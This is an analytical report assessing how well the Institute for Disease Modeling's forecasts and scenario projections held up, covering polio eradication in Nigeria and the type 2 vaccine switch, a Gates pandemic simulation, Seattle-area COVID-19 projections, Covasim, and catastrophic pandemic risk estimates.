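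In a note added in August 2016, McCarthy and colleagues wrote that their Kano estimate depended on continued vaccination and good surveillance, and that neither existed in the inaccessible parts of Borno. They inferred that surveillance had probably failed there, since five years of undetected transmission was extremely unlikely in every model. This is almost certainly right, and the Kano estimate may well have been correct, because the virus turned up in another state. But this explanation makes the elimination estimate a scenario projection, which holds only if surveillance works. Famulare had stated his 84% as a forecast, which has to allow for the chance that surveillance fails.

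The miss alone is weak evidence about calibration, because events given an 84% probability should fail to occur about one time in six, and those given 93% about one time in fourteen. The same hidden virus caused both failures, so they count as one. The miss does favour more cautious forecasts. Famulare's 93% left a 7% probability for the true outcome, and a forecast of 50% at the end of 2015 would have given it about seven times as much.

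Another forecast in the same paper is more damaging. Famulare gave a 95% chance that, if the virus survived to cause another case, that case would appear by the end of 2015. On his main assumptions, the virus therefore had less than a 1% chance of surviving (16%) and then staying hidden for the rest of the year (5%). Bad luck is an unlikely explanation, and the Borno investigation supplies a better one.

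The paper also had two successes. Famulare thought that an established type 2 strain descended from the oral vaccine was probably still spreading, and its next known case began on 16 May 2015. This was near the middle of his prediction, with 54% of the simulated waits shorter than the actual one. He also gave a probability of over 99% that wild type 3 had disappeared, and the global certification commission declared it eradicated in October 2019 (Thompson and Kalkowska, 2020, *Reflections on Modeling Poliovirus Transmission and the Polio Eradication Endgame*). Neither was a demanding test. We cannot tell from one well-timed case whether the predicted range was too wide or too narrow, and nobody had found type 3 anywhere since November 2012. Three viruses in one country are also far too few to measure a model's calibration.

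### Why countries withdrew the type 2 vaccine

The oral polio vaccine contains live, weakened virus. Vaccinated children pass it on, which helps immunise the people around them. But where few people are immune, the virus can keep spreading until it regains the ability to paralyse. It is then called vaccine-derived poliovirus.

Wild type 2 poliovirus last appeared in 1999, so by 2015 the type 2 part of the vaccine was protecting children only against descendants of the vaccine itself. Adamu and colleagues report that type 2 accounted for more than 94% of confirmed circulating vaccine-derived viruses between 2006 and 2015. In April 2016, 155 countries switched to an oral vaccine that contains only types 1 and 3. They also introduced an injected vaccine, made from killed virus, which protects children from type 2 paralysis but does little to stop them spreading the virus.

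The best tool for stopping any type 2 outbreak that had survived the switch was the oral type 2 vaccine, but it could start new outbreaks among children born since the withdrawal. IDM published two models of this risk, in October 2017 and April 2018. They came too late to inform the withdrawal decision but could still guide later decisions.

*The risk of type 2 oral polio vaccine use* (McCarthy, Chabot-Couture and colleagues, 2017) used EMOD to simulate a vaccination campaign of about 2 million doses in north-western Nigeria, within a model of 16 West African countries. A new outbreak strain counted as established if the vaccine virus was still circulating outside the campaign area nine months later. In a broad range of scenarios, the chance of this passed 50% at some point between 18 months and four years after the withdrawal (October 2017 to April 2020).

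Most of that range comes from uncertainty about how well the virus spreads once it has fully regained its strength. The risk was already high after 18 months with an R of 3 among young children, but still minimal after five years with an R of 1.2. McCarthy and colleagues nevertheless supported using the vaccine against outbreaks, because letting a paralysing virus spread was a known harm, while the vaccine would only possibly seed a new one. They wanted early campaigns to cover a wide area quickly, while most children were still immune.

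In *Assessing the stability of polio eradication*, Famulare, Selinger and colleagues (2018) modelled how polio spreads among household members and playmates, using old studies from Louisiana, Houston and northern India. Transmission depended heavily on how much infected stool a child swallows. They estimated 5 micrograms a day for Houston in 1960 and about 230 for northern India in the 2000s, though the Indian figure could be anywhere from 1 to 1,800. The vaccine strains are 1,000 to 10,000 times less likely than wild virus to paralyse, but only 4 to 10 times less infectious. At the Indian dose, the difference in infectiousness hardly matters, so in a population without immunity the vaccine virus would spread almost as well as the wild one.

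Famulare and colleagues predicted that the risk of new outbreaks would rise substantially between early 2018 and mid-2019 in many poor regions that had not had type 2 campaigns since the withdrawal. By then a typical family would have two children born after the withdrawal. They said their model could not give the absolute probability or size of an outbreak, so the prediction covers only direction and timing.

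### The outbreaks that followed

The rise came at roughly the time both papers had suggested. Reported cases of type 2 vaccine-derived polio rose from 71 in five countries in 2018 to 353 in 16 countries in 2019, according to Thompson and Kalkowska. In Nigeria, a strain that emerged in Jigawa in January 2018 spread to 11 other states and reached Niger and Cameroon.

This supports the models' general warning, but case counts cannot confirm the 50% figure. Some outbreaks descended from virus already spreading before the withdrawal, while McCarthy and colleagues modelled only outbreaks that later campaigns would start. A second Nigerian strain appeared in Sokoto in January 2018, thirteen months after health workers had given type 2 vaccine there. The timing fits the feared cycle but does not establish where the strain came from. Testing the probability would require tracing many campaigns in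 conditions like those in the model and counting how many seeded a lasting strain.

Both IDM papers had called for a vaccine that could immunise without this danger. A genetically more stable type 2 oral vaccine then came into use under an emergency listing, and by February 2023 health workers had given more than 585 million doses in 27 countries. Early experience suggested that it might still sometimes revert and might work less well across a population than the old vaccine.

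The new vaccine may matter less than how well countries deliver it. In Thompson, Kalkowska and Badizadegan (2023), in *Looking back at prospective modeling of outbreak response strategies*, Kid Risk, the rival modelling group that objected to IDM's move into the foundation, returned to its own predictions. Before the withdrawal it had estimated a 94% chance of success if countries followed its recommended outbreak response. That meant at least four rounds of vaccination, each reaching 80% of the targeted children. In practice countries usually began with two rounds, and coverage in the model's version of what happened was as low as 15% in some places. Kid Risk reran its model from the conditions of late 2016 and estimated the chance that type 2 transmission would have ended by the close of 2026:

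| Type 2 oral vaccine used in outbreaks | Response as delivered | Response as recommended |
|---|---|---|
| Older vaccine | 34% | 89% |
| Newer vaccine, if it sometimes reverts | 33% | 93% |
| Newer vaccine, if it never reverts | 64% | 100% |

These figures assume that all countries also give the injected vaccine routinely. With the older vaccine, worse starting conditions and updated risks account for roughly five percentage points of the fall from 94%, and weaker campaigns for another 55. This analysis is close to what Howerton and Lessler propose, which is to rerun a projection under the conditions that occurred, although Kid Risk also updated some inputs with what it had learned since. The result is also convenient for Kid Risk because it implies, though nobody can check, that the plan would probably have worked if countries had taken the group's advice.

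Wild type 1 poliovirus has persisted in Pakistan and Afghanistan, where reported cases rose from 33 in 2018 to 175 in 2019. By early 2023, seven years after the type 2 oral vaccine was withdrawn to end type 2 cases, type 2 viruses were causing most of the polio cases reported worldwide. In 2024, Thompson and Badizadegan called the withdrawal a failure.

### How often models changed polio policy

Kid Risk has also written the main reviews of whether any of this modelling affected decisions. These reviews cover its own field and advice, so its complaints about being ignored need some caution, though its admissions about its models are more persuasive.

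Thompson and Kalkowska found that modelling changed policy only in some cases, and that other considerations carried more weight in many key decisions. The eradication initiative did adopt faster outbreak responses, vaccine stockpiles and a coordinated withdrawal of the oral vaccine. But it also made the injected vaccine a condition of the 2016 switch, which Kid Risk had not recommended, and went ahead with the switch before some countries, including Nigeria and Pakistan, had built up enough type 2 immunity. Modelling groups also sometimes disagreed, so officials could often find a model that supported what they preferred.

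The same review acknowledges that Kid Risk's earlier projections assumed the initiative and governments would carry out all of its recommendations. The 94% figure made no allowance for campaigns that started late or repeatedly missed the same children, so it would have badly misled a decision-maker who read it as a forecast. IDM's elimination estimates had a similar weakness because they assumed a surveillance system that part of Nigeria did not have.

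Between 2020 and 2024, the number of modelling groups supported by the initiative's partners doubled to six, and the groups published more. Thompson and Badizadegan nevertheless judge that the overall influence of modelling declined, partly because decisions had become more decentralised and the groups' findings more varied. They give one clear example of influence, which concerns the same question Famulare had tried to answer. Kid Risk built a separate model of Borno and neighbouring Yobe to estimate the probability that wild type 1 was still spreading there undetected. The African certification commission used the results to support its 2020 decision to certify the region free of wild polio.

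## Pandemic influenza and COVID-19: scenarios, projections and outcomes

IDM's malaria and polio models could draw on decades of data, but modellers of a new pandemic start with almost none, so their results depend even more on their assumptions. IDM's best-known pandemic figure predates COVID-19 and is almost impossible to check. IDM's COVID-19 projections for the Seattle area are much easier to compare with what happened.

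### The simulation of 33 million deaths

Gates (2018), in *Shattuck Lecture Innovation for Pandemics*, showed an animated IDM simulation of a new pandemic, caused by a deadly germ that spreads easily through the air, as the 1918 influenza did. In the simulation, nearly 33 million people die in six months. Gates had already cited the figure, as 33.3 million deaths, in a TED talk reported by Fortune (2015).

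Gates gave no reproduction number or fatality rate, and he did not explain how people and governments in the model respond. IDM does not seem to have published the method. A 2015 article quoted in ILRI's *What keeps Bill Gates up at night?* adds that about 50 times as many people cross borders as in 1918, and the disease would reach essentially every large city within 60 days. That article and Route Fifty's *What Bill Gates Fears Most* (2018) give the period as 250 days, or over eight months.

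The 1918 influenza killed an estimated 50 million of about 2 billion people, or 2.5%. The same share of the 7.6 billion people alive in 2018 would be 190 million, nearly six times IDM's figure. Modern antibiotics, a milder virus or a simulation that stops before the pandemic ends could each explain the gap, but nobody outside IDM can tell which applies without the missing assumptions.

The 33 million figure is a scenario projection with no probability attached, so COVID-19 neither confirms nor refutes it. COVID-19 was also caused by a different pathogen, and governments responded with restrictions that the simulation may not have included. In the same lecture, Gates made two forecasts. He saw a "significant probability" of a large and lethal pandemic in our lifetimes, and he thought the next threat would more than likely be an unknown pathogen rather than influenza. Both look accurate after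 COVID-19, but neither included a numerical probability that could be scored.

Gates also used the lecture to launch a $12 million challenge, funded with Larry Page's family, to develop a universal influenza vaccine. The simulation helped him argue for the money, but there is no evidence that it determined the decision to fund the challenge or the amount.

### King and Snohomish counties in March 2020

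On 10 March 2020 Washington State had 267 confirmed cases of COVID-19 and 24 deaths, mostly in King and Snohomish counties, in and around Seattle. Klein, Hagedorn and colleagues (2020), in *Model-based estimates of COVID-19 burden in King and Snohomish counties*, projected the outbreak to 7 April. Their simulation began with one infected traveller on 15 January. Infections doubled every 6.2 days, and 1.6% of infected people died, on average three weeks after infection. The modellers ran it with four levels of social distancing:

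| Cut in transmission from 10 March | People infected by 7 April | Deaths expected among them, including later ones |
|---|---|---|
| None | 25,000 | 400 |
| 25% | 9,700 | 160 |
| 50% | 4,800 | 100 |
| 75% | 1,700 | 30 |

The projection was that about 80 people would die by 7 April if behaviour did not change. The actual number was 305, made up of 244 deaths in King County, according to *Update for April 8, 2020* (2020) on the county health department's blog, Public Health Insider, and 61 in Snohomish, according to The Herald's *Local COVID-19 cases might have peaked, health official says*.

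This test is fairer than most tests of projections because the choice of scenario hardly affects it. Assuming a three-week delay between infection and death, most people who died by 7 April had caught the virus by about 17 March. Distancing had barely begun to work by then, and any effect it had would have reduced deaths. The model's projection was therefore too low by a factor of almost four, even in what Klein and colleagues called a worst case.

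The paper's own figures gave reason to expect more deaths. If the state's 24 deaths had doubled every 6.2 days, they would have reached about 550 by 7 April. That would also have been wrong, and many of the early deaths came from one nursing home, but it would have been closer than 80. IDM later found a likely reason for the error. In *Sustained reductions in transmission have led to declining COVID-19 prevalence*, Thakkar, Burstein and colleagues (2020) had to assume about 39 infected people on 15 January, rather than one, to match the deaths in King County. They did not believe there had really been 39, and suspected several undetected introductions, an early superspreading event or a slightly higher reproduction number.

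The Herald compared 5,145 confirmed cases in the two counties with the projected 25,000 infections, and Snohomish's county executive called the result "much better than we feared". But most infected people never had a positive test. Thakkar and colleagues estimated that about 15% of infections in King County were eventually confirmed, with a range of 5% to 37%. If the same was true in Snohomish, the roughly 5,300 cases in the two counties' own counts imply about 35,000 infections, with a plausible range of 15,000 to 105,000. The outbreak was probably larger than projected for no change in behavior, even though people had cut their contacts sharply.

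Klein and colleagues also forecast that recent distancing measures would cut transmission by between 0% and 25%. They based this partly on a 2019 snowstorm, when closed schools and empty roads had reduced the spread of respiratory viruses by 16% to 52%, with ordinary coronaviruses at the low end. Public Health Insider's *Staying home and limiting contact with others is helping but must continue* (2020) reports that IDM soon found a much bigger change, with R falling by about half between late February and 18 March. In *Physical distancing is working and still needed to prevent COVID-19 resurgence* (2020), Thakkar, Burstein and colleagues put R at 0.73 on 25 March, down from around 3, a larger fall than their own short-term forecast had allowed for. Part of the difference came from stricter orders issued after 10 March, so the forecast was less wrong than it looks.

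The working paper therefore underestimated both the initial number of infections and the effect of distancing, errors that pushed its projections in opposite directions. Its advice was still sound, because Klein and colleagues called for stronger measures as soon as possible, and a larger outbreak would have made those measures more urgent.

### What officials did with the reports

Governor Jay Inslee banned gatherings of more than 250 people in three counties on 11 March, the day IDM released the working paper. The Chronicle's *Without social distancing 400 could die from coronavirus in Western Washington* describes the modelling as "apparently one of the factors" he consulted. That is weak evidence that the modelling changed his mind, since he already knew the outbreak was growing.

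The later reports had a clearer role as public arguments for keeping restrictions in place. When IDM found that R had halved, the county health officer, Jeff Duchin, warned that nobody should take this as a reason to relax. The state used the next report in the same way, as the Washington State Commission on Hispanic Affairs' *Distancing efforts working and must continue in key Washington counties* shows. In late April, Public Health Insider's *COVID-19 transmission decline slowing, rapid rise at risk without continued social distancing* (2020) cited IDM's estimate that R had been 0.94 on 4 April (range 0.55 to 1.33) and argued that even partial relaxation would be risky without new measures.

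These were estimates of the recent past rather than forecasts, and IDM revised them as data arrived. By the end of April, Thakkar and colleagues thought that R had been below 1 since 29 March. They had also stopped using Facebook data on people's movements to estimate the most recent values of R, because movement no longer tracked transmission.

### How Covasim works

Officials could not use the March model to estimate the effect of closing schools, because it treated all contacts alike. IDM then built Covasim, an agent-based model, originally to inform decisions in Washington State. Kerr, Stuart and colleagues describe the model in *Covasim* (2021).

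The software first creates simulated people of different ages and connects them through households, schools, workplaces and the wider community. Each simulated person, or agent, can represent several real ones. The King County model used 225,000 agents to represent 2.25 million residents, according to *Improving Policy-Oriented Agent-Based Modeling with History Matching* (2025), which revisits how that model was fitted.

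For each simulated day, the software calculates whether infected people pass on the virus. In the simplest version, everyone has 20 contacts a day and an infected person has a 1.6% chance of infecting each of them. An infected person therefore causes an average of 0.32 new infections a day, or about 2.6 over eight infectious days. In the more realistic version, the daily chance of infection is about 5% for a household member, 1% for a classmate or colleague, and 0.5% for someone in the community. Infected people are twice as infectious early on as they are later, and some are far more infectious than others.

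In the model, people become infectious about four and a half days after exposure, and those who develop symptoms do so about a day later. The chance of dying rises with age, from 0.002% for an infected child under ten to 16% for an infected person over 90. If hospitals run out of beds, the risk of death for critically ill patients doubles.

The model represents measures against the virus by changing these numbers. Closing schools removes school contacts, and masks lower the chance of infection per contact. Modellers set how many people with symptoms get a test, how long the result takes, and what share of contacts tracers find. By default, isolating after a positive test cuts a person's transmission by 70% at home and 90% elsewhere. Vaccination reduces the chance of infection and of symptoms. The 2021 version did not yet include waning protection or differences between variants.

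Many combinations of parameter values can match a place's reported cases and deaths equally well, so modellers usually fix most parameters at published figures and adjust only a few, such as the transmission probability. For King County in November 2020, Kerr and colleagues used eight combinations that all fitted the data.

The modellers then projected the effect of new restrictions, such as limits on indoor dining, that were due to start on 16 November, assuming they would cut transmission by 15%. Cases had been rising fast, but in the model this modest cut was enough to stop the rise, and the rise did stop. Deaths were higher than projected, though still within the 80% range, probably because the modellers assumed that infections would stay concentrated among younger adults. The projection was a success in a scenario that came true, but it is a single example that the modellers chose to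 publish. Their claim that daily infections would have been three times as high by the end of the year without the restrictions cannot be checked.

A larger test gave worse results. In *Frequent and unpredictable changes in COVID-19 policies and restrictions reduce the accuracy*, Houdroge, Palmer and colleagues (2023) checked Covasim projections that a mostly Australian team had made in mid-2020 to help choose sites for a vaccine trial. The team had projected cases from 15 September to 31 October in 72 places, using five scenarios for each. The actual count fell between the lowest and highest scenarios in only 27 places. The projections were too low in 78% of the other 45.

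Wrong assumptions about policy explain much of this. Where governments changed restrictions in a different direction or at a different time than assumed, only 2 of 21 projections were within range. But even where the policy assumption was right, only 25 of 51 were. Some of the correct projections also had very wide ranges. New York's ran from 741 to 416,358 new infections, too wide to be much help to a sponsor choosing where to run a trial.

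### Reopening schools in the UK

As British schools prepared in the summer of 2020 to reopen to all pupils, *Determining the optimal strategy for reopening schools* (Panovska-Griffiths, Kerr and colleagues, 2020) used Covasim to estimate how much testing would be needed to prevent a second wave with schools open full-time. If tracers could reach 68% of contacts, 75% of people with symptoms would need a test. If tracers could reach only 40%, 87% would need one. Without enough testing and tracing, the model projected a second wave 2.0 to 2.3 times the size of the first, peaking in December.

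In *Modelling the potential impact of mask use in schools and society* (2021), Panovska-Griffiths, Kerr and colleagues from the same group estimated that in August 2020 only about 24% of people with symptoms were getting a test, and tracers were reaching 47% to 50% of contacts. The testing figure comes from fitting Covasim itself, so it is not independent evidence, but it is so far below 75% that it is fairly safe to conclude that the conditions for avoiding a second wave did not exist.

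A large second wave followed, peaking in early January 2021. This supports the warning, but not the model's predicted date or size. The original study had assumed a return to 90% of normal, but people had about 4 contacts a day over the summer, compared with 11 before the pandemic. England then entered a second lockdown in November, and a more transmissible variant spread before Christmas. The reduced contact and the lockdown would have made the wave smaller or later, while the variant made it larger, so a roughly correct peak could easily have come from errors that cancelled out.

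### Small errors in R and reactions to warnings

Long projections of an epidemic are difficult because errors in R compound. If R is 1.1, the number of new infections per generation grows by a factor of $1.1^{12}$, or about 3, over 12 generations, which take two to three months for COVID-19. If R is 1.3, it grows by a factor of $1.3^{12}$, or about 23. A difference of 0.2 in R, which is hard to detect in a few weeks of noisy data, changes the projected number of new infections more than sevenfold.

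The best estimate of the reproduction number (R) in King County for 4 April 2020 was 0.94, with a range of 0.55 to 1.33. If R had stayed at 0.94 for 12 generations, new infections would have roughly halved. They would have grown 31-fold at the top of the range and almost disappeared at the bottom. When Thakkar and colleagues added longer projections to their April report, they showed three paths for R and wrote that they could not say with confidence which was most likely.

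People also react to projections. If a model assumes that R will stay at 1.3, and people respond to the resulting headlines by cutting their contacts by a quarter, R falls to 0.975 and the projected 23-fold rise becomes a slow decline. The projection then looks like a false alarm, although it may have been right about what would have happened otherwise. Kerr and colleagues point out that an optimistic projection can also lead a government to relax too early and so bring about a worse outcome.

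People's reactions to a warning do make a projection hard to judge, but they can also be used to excuse any error. They do not explain the model's error on deaths in King and Snohomish counties, because a reaction to the warning could only have made its number look too high. They also do not excuse an error in a forecast, which has to allow for how people will react.

### Forecasts with a score

From 2020, the US COVID-19 Forecast Hub collected weekly forecasts from modelling groups in a common format, with probabilities attached, and compared them with what happened. Houdroge and colleagues note that the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention listed 37 independent models and combined their output into an "ensemble" forecast.

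In 2022, Cramer and colleagues published an evaluation of the hub's forecasts of deaths. The ensemble was more consistently accurate than any individual model, probably because different models' errors partly cancelled. Errors 20 weeks ahead were three to five times as large as errors one week ahead. Combining models doesn't help when they all make the same error. Lopez and colleagues reported in 2024 that even the best forecasts of cases were unreliable when the epidemic changed direction. During the growth phases of three large waves, when hospitals most needed a warning, ranges that should have contained the true number 95% of the time did so less than half the time.

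Kerr and colleagues mention many uses of Covasim but no hub entries, so IDM probably did not submit forecasts from it to the hub. IDM's COVID-19 work has no record like the hub's hundreds of comparable forecasts. The nearest substitute is the 72-place study, but its ranges came from scenarios with no stated probabilities, so its 27 successes do not show whether the ranges were well calibrated.

### Estimates of catastrophic pandemics

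Forecasts of the disasters that Gates was warning about are even harder to score. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict, ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. It asked experts and "superforecasters", people with an unusually good record on short-term questions, to estimate the risk of various catastrophes by 2100. It defined a catastrophe as the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years. Ten percent is around 800 million people, or 24 times the toll in IDM's influenza simulation.

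The median superforecaster put the probability of a catastrophe caused by an engineered pathogen at 0.8%, while the median expert in the field put it at 3%. Months of discussion did little to bring the two groups' estimates closer. The institute's 2025 analysis of the tournament's short-term questions did not resolve the disagreement, because it found that experts and superforecasters had been about equally accurate and that people's accuracy on those questions had no clear relation to how much long-term risk they saw.

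The question about a catastrophic pandemic will provide very little evidence about which group's estimate was better unless one occurs. If the century ends without one, the superforecasters will have given that outcome a probability of 99.2% and the experts 97%, which would favour the superforecasters' lower estimate of the risk by a factor of only 1.02.
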